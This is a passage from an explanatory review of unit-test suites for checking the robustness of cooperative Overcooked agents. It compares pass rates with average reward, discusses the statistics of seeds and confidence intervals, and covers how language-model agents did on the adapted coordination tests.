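The researchers fitted the agent's settings to human games with Metropolis sampling, which repeatedly proposes a random change to the settings and tends to keep changes that make the recorded actions more probable. They used the most probable settings for the single planning partner. For the hand-adjusted partners in the populations, they varied $N$ from 1 to 4 and shifted the probability of pausing by up to 0.2 above or below its fitted value.

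### Similar rewards, very different pass rates

The two measures differ most clearly for agents that used no reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the suite on a planning agent with the most capable settings, the planning agent fitted to human play, and the best clone for each layout. The table shows their average results across the four layouts.

| Agent | State tests | Partner tests | Partner-memory tests | Validation reward |
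|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | not reported |
| Planning agent, fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Clone of human players | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The fitted planning agent and the clone differed by only 5.9 points in validation reward, less than a third of a soup per game. Yet the clone failed 79% of the state tests, while the planning agent failed only 19%. A developer who looked only at the rewards would see little difference between the agents and could easily choose the clone, perhaps because it takes less work to build.

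The clone could do well in ordinary games because those games mostly resemble the recordings it learned from. Half of its partners were also clones, which probably kept the games within familiar states. The state tests remove this advantage by starting the game in an unusual state. The clone passed more than twice as many partner tests as state tests, perhaps because many partner tests can begin in an ordinary kitchen.

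The human-like faults of the fitted planning agent lowered its pass rate by only 5 points on state tests, but by more than 20 on the other two kinds of test. This is plausible because a cook who seldom steps aside, or forgets to allow for the other cook, will struggle most when the partner does something inconvenient. Pausing may also have made the agent miss some time limits. As the previous section explained, even the capable planning agent's 75% on the memory tests is not evidence of memory.

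None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. In the full paper, Knott and colleagues state this limit for all "the agents we tested", which can't include the planning agents in the table. On their poster, they make clear that they mean the deep reinforcement learning agents. Those agents therefore did worse than the fitted planning agent on state and partner tests, regardless of how they were trained.

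### Diverse starts raised pass rates but not reward

Agents that practised with diverse starts passed noticeably more tests, especially state tests, as the researchers had predicted. Pass rates rose for all but one combination of test category and partner type. But the validation reward stayed the same or fell, depending on the practice partners, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no reason to use diverse starts.

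Knott and colleagues described the effect on reward differently in two publications. In the full paper, they reported that reward stayed the same with clones and fell with planning agents. In their conference abstract, they reported that it stayed the same with one partner and fell with 20. Taken literally, the two descriptions agree about only two of the four combinations of partner type and number. They agree that reward stayed the same with one clone and fell with 20 planning agents.

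| Practice partners | Effect of diverse starts on reward, full paper | Effect on reward, conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
| One clone | No change | No change |
| 20 clones | No change | Lower |
| One planning agent | Lower | No change |
| 20 planning agents | Lower | Lower |

The full paper reports higher pass rates on state and partner tests, while the abstract reports them on state and partner-memory tests. The safest conclusion is that diverse starts helped on state tests but did not raise validation reward, and lowered it for agents practising with 20 planning agents.

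Knott and colleagues compare this to a result in image classification, where making a network more robust to deliberately altered images can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. In Overcooked, the tradeoff may arise because a small network has to learn to act in more kinds of state, which leaves less training for the ordinary routine that earns most of the points.

This differs from the later work of Gessler and colleagues, where a wider range of starting states sharply raised average scores with new partners. Differences in training may explain why. Gessler and colleagues' agents had practised only with themselves, so they had seen little outside their own routine. Knott and colleagues' agents practised with imitations of people, whose mistakes and pauses had probably already taken the agents into a wider range of states. Gessler and colleagues' starting states also closely matched the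 agents' later games, whereas states from human games may be less useful preparation for the 20 validation partners.

Diverse starts did not always help. In Center Pots, agents that practised with a planning agent passed fewer partner tests with diverse starts than without them. The researchers do not explain why.

### One planning partner instead of one clone

Knott and colleagues expected agents to learn more about unusual states from a planning partner than from a clone, because clones are unreliable outside the recorded states. With ordinary starts, agents that practised with one planning agent did pass more state tests than agents that practised with one clone. They did about as well or worse on the other two kinds of test, and the two groups had almost identical validation rewards.

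The researchers infer that a planning partner increases the number of states an agent can handle but makes it less capable on average. A developer could not have discovered this from the reward. It is also a reason to report the three kinds of test separately, because an overall average could hide a gain on state tests if the agent did worse on the others.

With diverse starts, the planning partner's average advantage on state tests disappeared. Knott and colleagues suggest that the planning partner had taught the agent about states that it could also learn about from human games, so having both brought no further benefit. Agents with both did slightly better on state tests than agents with diverse starts alone in Center Objects and Room, but worse in Bottleneck.

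Diverse starts require recordings of people but no theory of how they play. A planning agent takes a lot of work to write, but it can play in a new kitchen for which no recordings exist. Based on these results, a designer who already has suitable recordings would gain little on state tests by also writing a planning agent.

### A mixed population raised reward but not pass rates

Agents that practised with ten clones and ten planning agents had a much higher validation reward than agents that practised with 20 clones, but the two groups' pass rates were about the same. The fifth prediction therefore failed on the tests, though it would have seemed partly right judging by the reward alone. Agents that practised with the mixed population did slightly better on partner tests and slightly worse on memory tests, but the researchers considered these differences small and saw no clear reason for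 them.

They think the reward rose mainly because the 20 validation partners were also half clones and half planning agents, so an agent that had practised with both kinds was better prepared for this particular evaluation. If all the validation partners had been clones, the same agent might have shown no gain.

However, this explanation is incomplete, because the whole gain came from Bottleneck. If familiarity with both kinds of partner were enough, the reward should also have risen in the other three kitchens, where the validation population had the same composition. Familiarity may matter more in Bottleneck, where an agent can lose a lot of time by misjudging whether its partner will back out of the corridor, but the experiments did not test this.

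An average over four layouts can hide such a pattern. For example, a hypothetical gain of 40 points in one kitchen and none in the other three averages to 10, the same as a gain of 10 in every kitchen. A developer would probably recommend the mixed population for a new kitchen if every kitchen had gained, but if only one had, the developer would want to know whether the new kitchen has a narrow corridor.

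Knott and colleagues are also more confident about this population in the abstract than in the full paper. The abstract lists as a key finding that the mixed population "achieved the greatest robustness", but also says that the tests showed no change. In the full paper, they write that this population gave their best results, but call their conclusions about specific training methods preliminary. The small differences in pass rates better support the full paper's more cautious wording.

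### Populations changed both measures together

When the researchers replaced one clone with a population of 20, every pass rate and the validation reward rose. When they replaced one planning agent with 20, the pass rates and the reward mostly stayed the same or fell. In both cases, a developer would have reached the same conclusion from either measure. The researchers count this as evidence against their first prediction, though they add that some changes will inevitably affect an agent's general ability, and therefore both measures.

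The researchers were surprised that the two populations had opposite effects, and they had no firm explanation. They suggested that the clones differ only slightly, because they learned from the same recordings, while the planning agents differ so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them. If so, a larger network or longer training might solve the problem.

Knott and colleagues trained a separate agent with each of the 20 planning agents, but only on Counter Circuit, one of the 2019 layouts. Pass rates and rewards varied widely depending on the partner, and an agent's reward was often a poor guide to its pass rates. They take the wide variation as support for the idea that the population was too diverse.

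The same variation could also mean that some of the planning agents were poor practice partners. The single planning agent had the settings that best fitted human play, while the researchers had changed the settings of the 20 by hand. Going from one partner to 20 therefore changed the quality of the partners as well as their variety. The comparison between clones has a similar flaw, because the single clone was the best of its group, but the population of clones still helped.

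Comparing against the separate agents could distinguish the two explanations. If an agent trained with all 20 partners does about as well as the average of the 20 separate agents, poor partners are enough to explain the result. If it does clearly worse than that average, practising with so many different partners is itself harmful. The comparison would have to use the same layout and type of starts for both.

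One kitchen, Center Pots, may have contributed a lot to the disappointing average. With diverse starts, agents trained there with 20 planning agents did much worse than the alternatives on memory tests and in validation reward. The researchers left this for future work.

### Larger and random populations

Adding more planning agents helped, but slowly. The pass rates and the validation reward rose as the population grew to 500, the largest size tested, with several small exceptions, particularly in Center Pots. Every population of planning agents still did much worse than the 20 clones or the mixed population.

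The gain from larger populations may be consistent with the idea that too much diversity is harmful. An agent that trains with 20 partners whose settings are widely spaced can learn a separate habit for each without learning what to do with a partner in between. With 500 partners in the same range, the settings are closer together, so the agent may learn a general rule more easily. But the largest populations might also have helped for another reason, such as containing more good practice partners.

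The researchers also compared planning agents with hand-picked settings to ones with random settings. The random population did better on average. The main exception was again Bottleneck, where hand-picked partners led to clearly higher validation rewards and pass rates on memory tests. For the other kitchens, there is little evidence that hand-picking the settings was worth the work.

Knott and colleagues' main claim is that pass rates and average reward are relatively uncorrelated, and the reference agents and diverse starts support it well. The evidence about which training method is best is much weaker, because several results depended on one kitchen or on how the researchers had chosen the partners.

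### Whether the results hold for later agents

No published study appears to have rerun the original four-layout suite on later agents. The closest is a master's thesis, *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), which adapted the suite to two other layouts, with 15 tests in 112 versions. The first layout, Asymmetric Advantages, places one cook closer to the serving area and the other closer to the onions. The second, Many Orders, is a cramped kitchen with onions, tomatoes and several recipes.

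Ruhdorfer tested agents trained in self-play and by two later methods, Hidden-Utility Self-Play and maximum entropy population-based training. The first uses practice partners with secret preferences. The second rewards a population of practice partners for behaving differently from one another. Ruhdorfer also measured average reward with 20 versions of Knott and colleagues' planning agent. The table includes a program that acts at random, for comparison.

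| Layout | Tested agent | State tests | Partner tests | Partner-memory tests | Reward with planning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Self-play | 26.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 188.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Maximum entropy | 52.0% | 81.2% | 67.4% | 257.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 44.9% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 276.8 |
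| Many Orders | Random actions | 0% | 53.3% | 0% | 3.3 |
| Many Orders | Self-play | 10.8% | 57.0% | 39.9% | 171.8 |
| Many Orders | Maximum entropy | 6.2% | 53.1% | 0% | 15.5 |
| Many Orders | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 53.2% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 333.4 |

Some of these agents passed well over 65% of the partner and memory tests, so by 2023 the limit that Knott and colleagues observed held only for state tests. The best pass rate on those was 60.8%, from a variant of the maximum entropy agent. Because the layouts and tests had changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better training.

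A pass rate needs a baseline, which the random program provides. In Many Orders, it passed 53.3% of the partner tests, probably because a cook wandering around a cramped kitchen often gets out of the way by accident. The maximum entropy agent's 53.1% there is therefore no evidence of skill, although the same rate would be impressive in Asymmetric Advantages, where the random program passed none.

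Pass rates and reward both showed large differences in ability, such as the poor performance of the maximum entropy agents in Many Orders, but they could rank agents of middling ability differently. Ruhdorfer trained a variant of the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent to also predict its partner's next goal. In Many Orders, this variant averaged 116.4 points with the planning agents, far below the self-play agent's 171.8, but it passed 37.4% of the state tests, compared with the self-play agent's 10.8%. The mismatch between reward and pass rate that Knott and colleagues found therefore also appeared with later training methods and in a kitchen they had not used.

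Teaching agents to predict their partners did not reliably raise pass rates. For the maximum entropy agents in Asymmetric Advantages, learning to predict the partner's next action and goal raised the pass rate on memory tests from 67.4% to 82.4%, but lowered it on partner tests from 81.2% to 65.0%. Ruhdorfer found no effect as strong as the one diverse starts had in the 2021 experiments.

Another experiment in the thesis revealed a failure much like those the memory tests are designed to detect. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play cook nearest the onions had learned to fill the pots and leave every delivery to its partner. When Ruhdorfer paired self-play agents with a script that only fills pots, the pairs averaged 169.0 points with the agent in one position and 0.6 with it in the other. The mean of the two, about 85 points, suggests mediocre play and hides that the pair delivered almost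 nothing in one position.

More recent studies still rely on average returns and people's opinions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked participants after each game whether the agent had frequently got in their way. The test in which an agent has to move out of its partner's path checks for the same fault. But a rating covers a whole game and depends on where the person wanted to go, so it is hard to tell from the rating in which situation the agent went wrong.

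The Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent in the table was one that Yu and colleagues had released. To check whether its results would replicate, Ruhdorfer trained another agent by the same method with a new population of practice partners. In Many Orders, the new agent's average reward with the planning agents was 116.4, compared with 333.4 for the released agent, and its pass rate on state tests was 38.3%, compared with 53.2%. Ruhdorfer suspects that chance differences between the two populations caused these gaps. If so, retraining only the final agent with new seeds and the same practice partners would not show how much a method's pass rate can vary.

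## How much a pass rate can be trusted

Ruhdorfer's two agents trained with the same method differed by 15 points on the state tests in one kitchen. Chance variation in the rollouts or in training can produce such a gap. Even a precisely measured pass rate can mislead if the tests are unfair or leave out important situations.

### Chance in the rollouts

Suppose an agent passes 30 of 50 independent rollouts. Write $\hat q$ for the measured pass rate, here 0.6, and $n$ for the number of rollouts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

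$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50}}\approx0.07$$

or about 7 points. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat q+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

which gives a range from 46% to 72%. If two agents each have 50 rollouts, a gap of less than about 19 points between them could easily be chance. Running 200 rollouts instead of 50 halves the standard error, and a simulator can do this cheaply.

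The Wilson interval also works when the pass rate is 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 50 rollouts, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain, but the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

These calculations assume that each rollout is a separate draw from the situations of interest, but in practice the 50 rollouts may share a few starting positions. In the earlier example, the agent passes from only three of five positions, so ten rollouts from each position will give 60% every time, with no sampling error. If the designer wants to know how the agent would do from other positions of the same kind, however, the sample is five positions, not 50 rollouts, and the standard error is about 22 points.

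### Why seeds are the unit of comparison

A developer about to release one particular agent should run many rollouts with it. *Let's Play Again* (2019) calls such an agent a "seeded model" and separates the variation in its scores from the variation between training runs. A researcher who claims that a training method produces robust agents needs to test several agents, because all the rollouts from one network share whatever it happened to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls reporting one seed "an anecdote" rather than evaluation. If a network never learned to pick things up from counters, 10,000 rollouts will measure this fault very precisely but won't show whether the next training run would produce it too.

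Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five seeds of one method have pass rates of 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%, each from 50 rollouts. Pooling all 250 rollouts gives a 95% interval from 54% to 66%. This interval is too narrow because it ignores the differences between the networks. Treating the five pass rates as the data gives a standard error of 5 points. Five values give only a rough estimate of how much seeds vary, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, and the interval runs from 46% to 74%.

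Knott and colleagues used the right unit, the seed, and their graphs show means and standard errors across five seeds. With five seeds, a bar extending one standard error either side of the mean is only about a 63% confidence interval. A 95% interval would be almost three times as wide.

Comparing two groups of five training runs can be badly misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though the method was the same. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split does not show how often the problem arises. But samples this small were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement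 learning paper in the 2017 study's review used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on a larger scale by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Each run's score for a game was the average of 100 plays of that game after training. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a smaller study would have reported. Median scores from a few runs varied enough to rank algorithms in the wrong order. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could produce an apparent 20% difference in the median.

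Most research groups cannot do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from a stratified bootstrap. For Overcooked, a researcher would take the five pass rates on each layout, draw five of them at random with replacement, and average the results over the layouts. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. In the Atari experiments, these intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three. The Overcooked interval would describe what might happen with new seeds on the same layouts, not with new layouts or new tests.

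Extra games can't make up for a shortage of trained agents or partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a moon-landing game in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers trained ten agents by each of four methods and recorded 6,000 games for every pairing of a method with a family of partners. One method's average score fell by 19.9 points with unfamiliar families, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 51.1 to a rise of 5.5. The interval was this wide because the researchers resampled the ten agents and their partners rather than individual games.

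Five seeds can still be enough to show a large and consistent effect. Suppose that all five agents from one method have higher pass rates than all five from another. If the methods were equally good, complete separation in either direction would occur only 0.8% of the time, in 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten agents into two groups of five. With three seeds each, the figure is 2 in 20, or 10%, so even complete separation would miss the usual 5% threshold. If seeds vary as much as in the worked example, five seeds per method are enough to establish a difference only if it is about 16 points or more.

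A researcher who makes many comparisons will also find some effects by chance. Knott and colleagues' experiment with diverse starts has four layouts, four choices of practice partner and three kinds of test, which makes 48 comparisons. At the 5% level, two or three would look like real effects even if diverse starts did nothing. The drop in partner-test results in Center Pots may therefore be due to chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

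### What averaging hides

Two agents can each pass 60% of a suite with ten types of test and still need different fixes. If one passes every type 60% of the time, better training in general might help it. If the other always passes six types and never passes the remaining four, it has four specific faults that a developer could work on one at a time.

The faults also affect a partner differently. If Agent A fails to step out of the way and the game continues from a similar state, it can try again, and if its attempts are independent, it succeeds within three tries 94% of the time. But Agent B will block the path for as long as its partner keeps pushing.

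Which agent is better depends on how often each situation arises and how much a failure costs. Let $f_i$ be the share of situations in use that are of type $i$, $h_i$ the harm that one failure causes, and $q_i$ the agent's pass rate on that type. The expected harm per situation is

$$\sum_i f_i\,h_i\,(1-q_i)$$

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the four types Agent B fails make up 10% of situations in use, and that a failure in one of them does ten times as much harm as a failure elsewhere.

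| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the ten types | 60% | 60% |
| Average weighted by frequency | 60% | 90% |
| Harm per 100 situations | 76 | 100 |

Agent B scores much better when the types are weighted by frequency, but worse when they are weighted by harm. A designer rarely knows either set of weights before release, so it is best to publish the pass rate for every type and let users apply their own weights.

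A plain average also weights the tests, so the choice of weights is unavoidable. Knott and colleagues' suite has five types of state test but only two types of partner-memory test. If the three kinds of test count equally, and types count equally within each kind, each memory type gets two and a half times the weight of each state type. For the planning agent fitted to human play, this weighting lowers the overall score from about 73% to 69%.

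Results for each layout matter for the same reason, since some of the 2021 findings came from a single kitchen. But splitting the results by layout means each pass rate is based on fewer rollouts, so each needs its own confidence interval.

The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, would be a poor choice for robustness tests. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores so that a few extreme results can't dominate, but in a test suite the bottom quarter contains the failures that the designer is looking for. If Agent B had ten seeds that all behaved alike, its interquartile mean would be 70%, compared with 60% for Agent A. Their performance profile, which plots the share of results above each possible score, suits robustness tests better. All of Agent A's results are above 50% and none are above 90%, while 60% of Agent B's are above both.

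### Whether a pass means what it should

A test's designer decides what counts as correct, and may be wrong. The best check is to have people take the same tests without knowing the success criteria. If only 12 of 20 people put the spare dish on a counter, the situation probably has more than one reasonable response. Knott and colleagues do not report a trial like this. In such a trial, people would need enough time to plan. At the pace of the CooT study, a limit of 15 steps would give them three seconds, so the tester should pause the game between moves. In a partner-memory test, people would also need to see what the partner did beforehand.

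A time limit can fail an agent that is sensible but slow. Suppose a task takes eight moves, and an agent always makes the right move but pauses on 60% of time steps, as the fitted planning agents do. It passes 21% of the time with a limit of 15 steps and 96% with a limit of 30. The best check is to run a capable reference agent, because its finishing times show how long competent play takes. The tester can add human-like pauses to that agent to see how much extra time is fair. Plotting the tested agent's pass rate against the time limit also helps distinguish a slow agent from a stuck one, because only the slow agent's pass rate will keep rising as the limit grows.

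A reference agent can also expose broken tests. Knott and colleagues' most capable planning agent failed 14% of the state tests. Watching these failures would show whether the agent or the tests were at fault.

A tester can also correct for accidental passes. If $q_0$ is the pass rate of a program that acts at random, a simple correction is

$$\frac{q-q_0}{1-q_0}$$

which is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for one that always passes. The released Hidden-Utility Self-Play agents that Ruhdorfer tested passed about 76% of the partner tests in both kitchens. The correction leaves this unchanged in Asymmetric Advantages but lowers it to 50% in Many Orders, where random actions often succeed.

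*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports how often programs for the card game Hanabi played a card despite having been told enough to know it was unplayable. A program that moved at random, which served as a control, made this mistake least often, so a low rate need not indicate skill. The researchers think the random program lost so early that the situation seldom arose.

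A cook can pass a partner-memory test without remembering its partner, by always doing the most urgent job. Random moves rarely imitate this strategy, so the right control for these tests is an agent without memory.

### What the list leaves out

A perfect score is evidence only about the situations tested. In a kitchen with 12 counter squares, each of which is empty or holds an onion, a dish or a soup, the counters alone have $4^{12}$ arrangements, or about 17 million. That doesn't count where the cooks stand or what is in the pots. For ordinary software, an engineer can often argue that one case represents thousands of similar ones. That argument is weaker for a neural network, which may respond to a plate that is irrelevant to the task. Knott and colleagues write that even a perfect score does not imply that an agent is robust, because it may have faults that nobody thought to test for.

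Test scores become less trustworthy once developers use them to guide training. If a developer adds the test states to the diverse starts, the agent may learn those states and little else. Choosing the agent with the best test score also inflates the reported score. Suppose five agents all have a true pass rate of 60%, and the developer runs 50 rollouts with each and releases the one that scores highest. On average, that agent's score will be about 68%. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of inflation in published results. Some researchers had reported the highest score during training instead of the score at the end, which raised their results by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

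Fixing a fault that a test has revealed is still worthwhile, but the developer then needs other tests to measure progress. One solution is to hide some versions of each situation, and some whole types of situation, from anyone who trains the agents. If an agent passes 90% of the public tests but 60% of similar hidden ones, it has probably learned the public tests. Knott and colleagues took a related precaution when they designed four new layouts, but they then published the whole suite so that others could reuse it. Anyone who now reports a score on it should say whether the tests influenced training.

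Knott and colleagues answer the objection about coverage by comparing a test suite with the method it replaces, which is measuring reward in random games. Those games seldom include rare situations. They do not offer a suite as proof of robustness. Their reply is fair, but random games can show how often failures happen with the partners and starting states used, which a suite cannot do.

The researchers also say that a test suite is never final, and that designers should work harder on better measures once agents routinely score well. Ruhdorfer's agents had already passed 80% of some kinds of test by 2023, so a new suite would probably need harder cases.

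### Whether pass rates predict play with people

No published study appears to have checked whether agents with higher pass rates do better with real people. The results of Knott and colleagues' games with people were too noisy for this comparison. Higher pass rates may well mean better teamwork, since a partner who blocks the way is hard to work with, but this remains an assumption.

Researchers have similarly assumed that scores in games between programs indicate how well an agent will play with people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes cross-play, in which separately trained agents play together, as a "cheap proxy" for an agent's potential with people. Wang and colleagues tested this idea while evaluating their toolkit of partners with hidden preferences. They ranked five training methods by their scores with people and with three kinds of partner program, then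 calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, so the table also shows the correlations recalculated without it.

| Layout | Partner programs | All five methods | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Hidden preferences | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Clones of people | 0.90 | 0.80 |
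| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | Hidden preferences | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Clones of people | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The methods ranked in much the same order with hidden-preference partners as with people, but five methods on two layouts are a small sample. Two random rankings of five methods have a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The results still show that the choice of partner program matters a great deal. In Counter Circuit, the other four methods ranked with self-play partners in nearly the opposite order to their ranking with people.

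Other evidence is limited too. Zhang and colleagues' agents had the highest average return with separately trained agents, with clones and with people, but this shows only that the top rank was the same for all three kinds of partner. Simmons and colleagues write that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold for people. They have planned a study in which 100 participants will play with agents from all four of their training methods.

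Siu and colleagues' study comes closest to testing something like a pass rate. They had 241 people play Hanabi with eight kinds of program and asked which partners they preferred. The human-AI team's final score predicted preference only weakly, and scores from games between programs predicted it weakly to moderately. How often a program made clearly good or clearly bad moves, such as discarding a card known to be playable, predicted preference better than the team's score did. Like a unit test, this measures behaviour where the right choice is clear. However, preference is not the same as performance, and with only eight programs, one of them random, a single program could strongly affect the correlation.

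A direct study of whether pass rates predict results with people would take agents with similar average rewards but different pass rates, and have each play with people who don't know the test results. It would need a fair number of agents, because with eight, the correlation between pass rate and results with people has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.44 for 20. Researchers could also check one type of test at a time. If an agent fails the test of moving out of its partner's path, they could find every moment in its games with people when it stood in someone's way, and measure how long it stayed there. One game may contain several such moments, so this would need fewer games than comparing final scores.

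## The same kind of test for language-model agents

A language model can play Overcooked if one program describes the kitchen to it in words and another turns its replies into moves. The model needs no training in the game, so a tester can put it in an unusual kitchen just by writing a description. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted Knott and colleagues' unit tests in this way. They picked 66 difficult situations by hand and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each, 198 in all.

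Twenty-five of the situations came from Overcooked, 28 from the card game Hanabi, and 13 from two pursuit games. In one pursuit game, two players corner a fugitive in a set of connected rooms, partly by opening and closing doors. In the other, the players repair two generators to open an exit, and both win if either gets out.

The first question about each situation tests whether the model understands the environment, the second whether it understands its partner's intentions or needs, and the third whether it can choose the best next action. As in the 2021 procedure, the researchers dropped any situation that seemed ambiguous. They ran every model on the whole set three times, and a program checked each reply against the expected answer, allowing for small differences in wording.

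### One kitchen, three questions

In one Overcooked situation, the model plays Alice, who stands at an onion dispenser holding an onion. Her partner, Bob, is next to the pots with empty hands. The first pot holds one of the three onions it needs and is six steps from Alice, but Bob is in the way. The second pot is empty and seven steps away. Both cooks can reach a shared counter square without taking a step.

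Agashe and colleagues illustrate the environment question with a different kitchen, asking how many onions a pot still needs. Here the answer would be two. The model only has to find the right line in the description and subtract.

For the partner question, the model has to choose Bob's intended action from a list of 13. Bob could fetch an onion or a dish from various places, wait, or move away. He probably wants an onion, since he is beside a pot that needs two. Alice is holding the nearest onion, so he may be waiting for her to pass it, or he may be about to walk seven steps to the other dispenser. The description leaves out his earlier moves, which might have shown which he intended, and the paper does not print the expected answer.

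The planning question has nine options, and the best is almost certainly to put the onion on the shared counter. Bob can pick it up and drop it in the pot within a few time steps, whereas Alice would have to walk six steps and then wait for him to move.

The question has one right answer only if the model may assume that Bob is paying attention. If he has left the keyboard, the onion will stay on the counter, and Alice should carry it to the second pot herself. She could find out whether he has left only by watching him for a while, so in an actual game this would be a partner-memory test.

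### Good games and poor answers

All the models are several generations old, so the results are now of historical interest. The best was OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, which answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly. Models generally did worse on the partner questions, and none reached 40% on the planning questions, where some open models did worse than random guessing.

Agashe and colleagues also had four of the models play whole games, and GPT-4-turbo did much better in these than its answers would suggest. On three of the five original layouts, GPT-4-turbo playing with a copy of itself outscored the agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained in self-play or in a small population. On Counter Circuit, for example, it averaged 160 points, compared with 140 for the better of those agents. It did worse on the other two layouts, with 173 points against 217 on Cramped Room and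 140 against 191 on Coordination Ring.

The GPT-4-turbo agent also did fairly well with clones of human players. On Counter Circuit it scored 140 from one starting position and 100 from the other, while an agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored about 107 from each. But the GPT-4-turbo agent played only one game from each position, and each soup is worth 20 points.

A model might play well and answer badly for several reasons. One is that the planning score pools all four games. Only 25 of the 66 planning questions came from Overcooked, so a model that answered all of those correctly and the rest incorrectly would score about 38%.

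Another is that a test question has one right answer, while in a game the second-best action is often nearly as good as the best. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a perfect pair needs 40 time steps per soup and delivers ten soups in 400 steps, for 200 points. Each soup requires five decisions from the tested agent, which chooses the best action 40% of the time and otherwise wastes two steps. Each soup then takes $5\times0.6\times2=6$ steps longer on average, and the pair still delivers eight soups. The agent would score 40% on a planning test, but the pair would earn 80% of the perfect score in the game.

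The researchers also deliberately chose difficult situations, and an ordinary game may contain few like them. In a game, the model also has help from other programs. One calculates the model's distance to every pot and dispenser, and another finds a path to whatever the model chooses and filters out impossible actions.

Only 66 of the 198 questions are about planning, so the planning score is less precise than a score based on all 198 would be. A model that gets 26 of the 66 right scores 39%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 51%. Asking each question three times reduces the noise from variation in the model's replies, but it doesn't test the model in any more situations.

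### What a correlation over four models can show

Agashe and colleagues tested whether the answers predict play by correlating the four models' question scores with their game scores. In Overcooked, the correlation was high for environment questions and more moderate for partner questions. In Hanabi, it was high for both. They conclude that an Overcooked player can rely mostly on reading the state of the kitchen, while a Hanabi player also has to reason about what its partner believes.

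This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and unrelated, their correlation over four pairs is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it will be above 0.8 in one study out of ten. The correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

Some models are also better at almost everything, a problem that a larger sample would not remove. The four models' average Overcooked scores correlate at about 0.89 with their Hanabi scores, although the two games supposedly demand different skills. A high correlation between scores on one type of question and scores in one game may therefore show only that GPT-4-turbo is more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo. To separate the skills, researchers would need models that understand the kitchen equally well but differ in how well they understand their partners.

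### New partners in Hanabi

The same study has a more direct test of how language models cope with unfamiliar partners. The researchers compared GPT-4-turbo with the Simplified Action Decoder, an agent trained in self-play that scores close to the maximum of 25 points in Hanabi when it plays with itself. Each played with two agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that stops agents from developing private codes, so their hints can be taken at face value.

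| Tested agent | With itself | With the first new partner | With the second new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |

The self-play agent lost more than half its score with either partner, because it had learned to read hints in a way that only its copies shared. GPT-4-turbo's score hardly changed. Its rise from 13.66 to 15.00 could easily be due to chance, since each average comes from only three games. GPT-4-turbo's lead over the self-play agent is clearer with the second partner, because those scores varied much less from game to game.

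The partners may have suited GPT-4-turbo. It had learned the game from written rules, so it probably took hints literally, as these partners meant them. A partner with strong conventions would be a harder test. GPT-4-turbo's score also had less room to fall, since it scored only 13.66 when paired with itself. An agent that plays at the same modest level with everyone is robust in one sense, but a pair can do much better, as the self-play agent's original score shows.

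GPT-4-turbo also depended on extra prompts. Before each move, the researchers had it interpret its partner's last action, then check that its chosen move was safe. Without the interpretation step, its average score with a copy of itself fell from 13.33 to 10.33 in a separate set of games. With neither step, it fell to 4.33, and the pair lost all three lives in every game.

### Answering instead of acting

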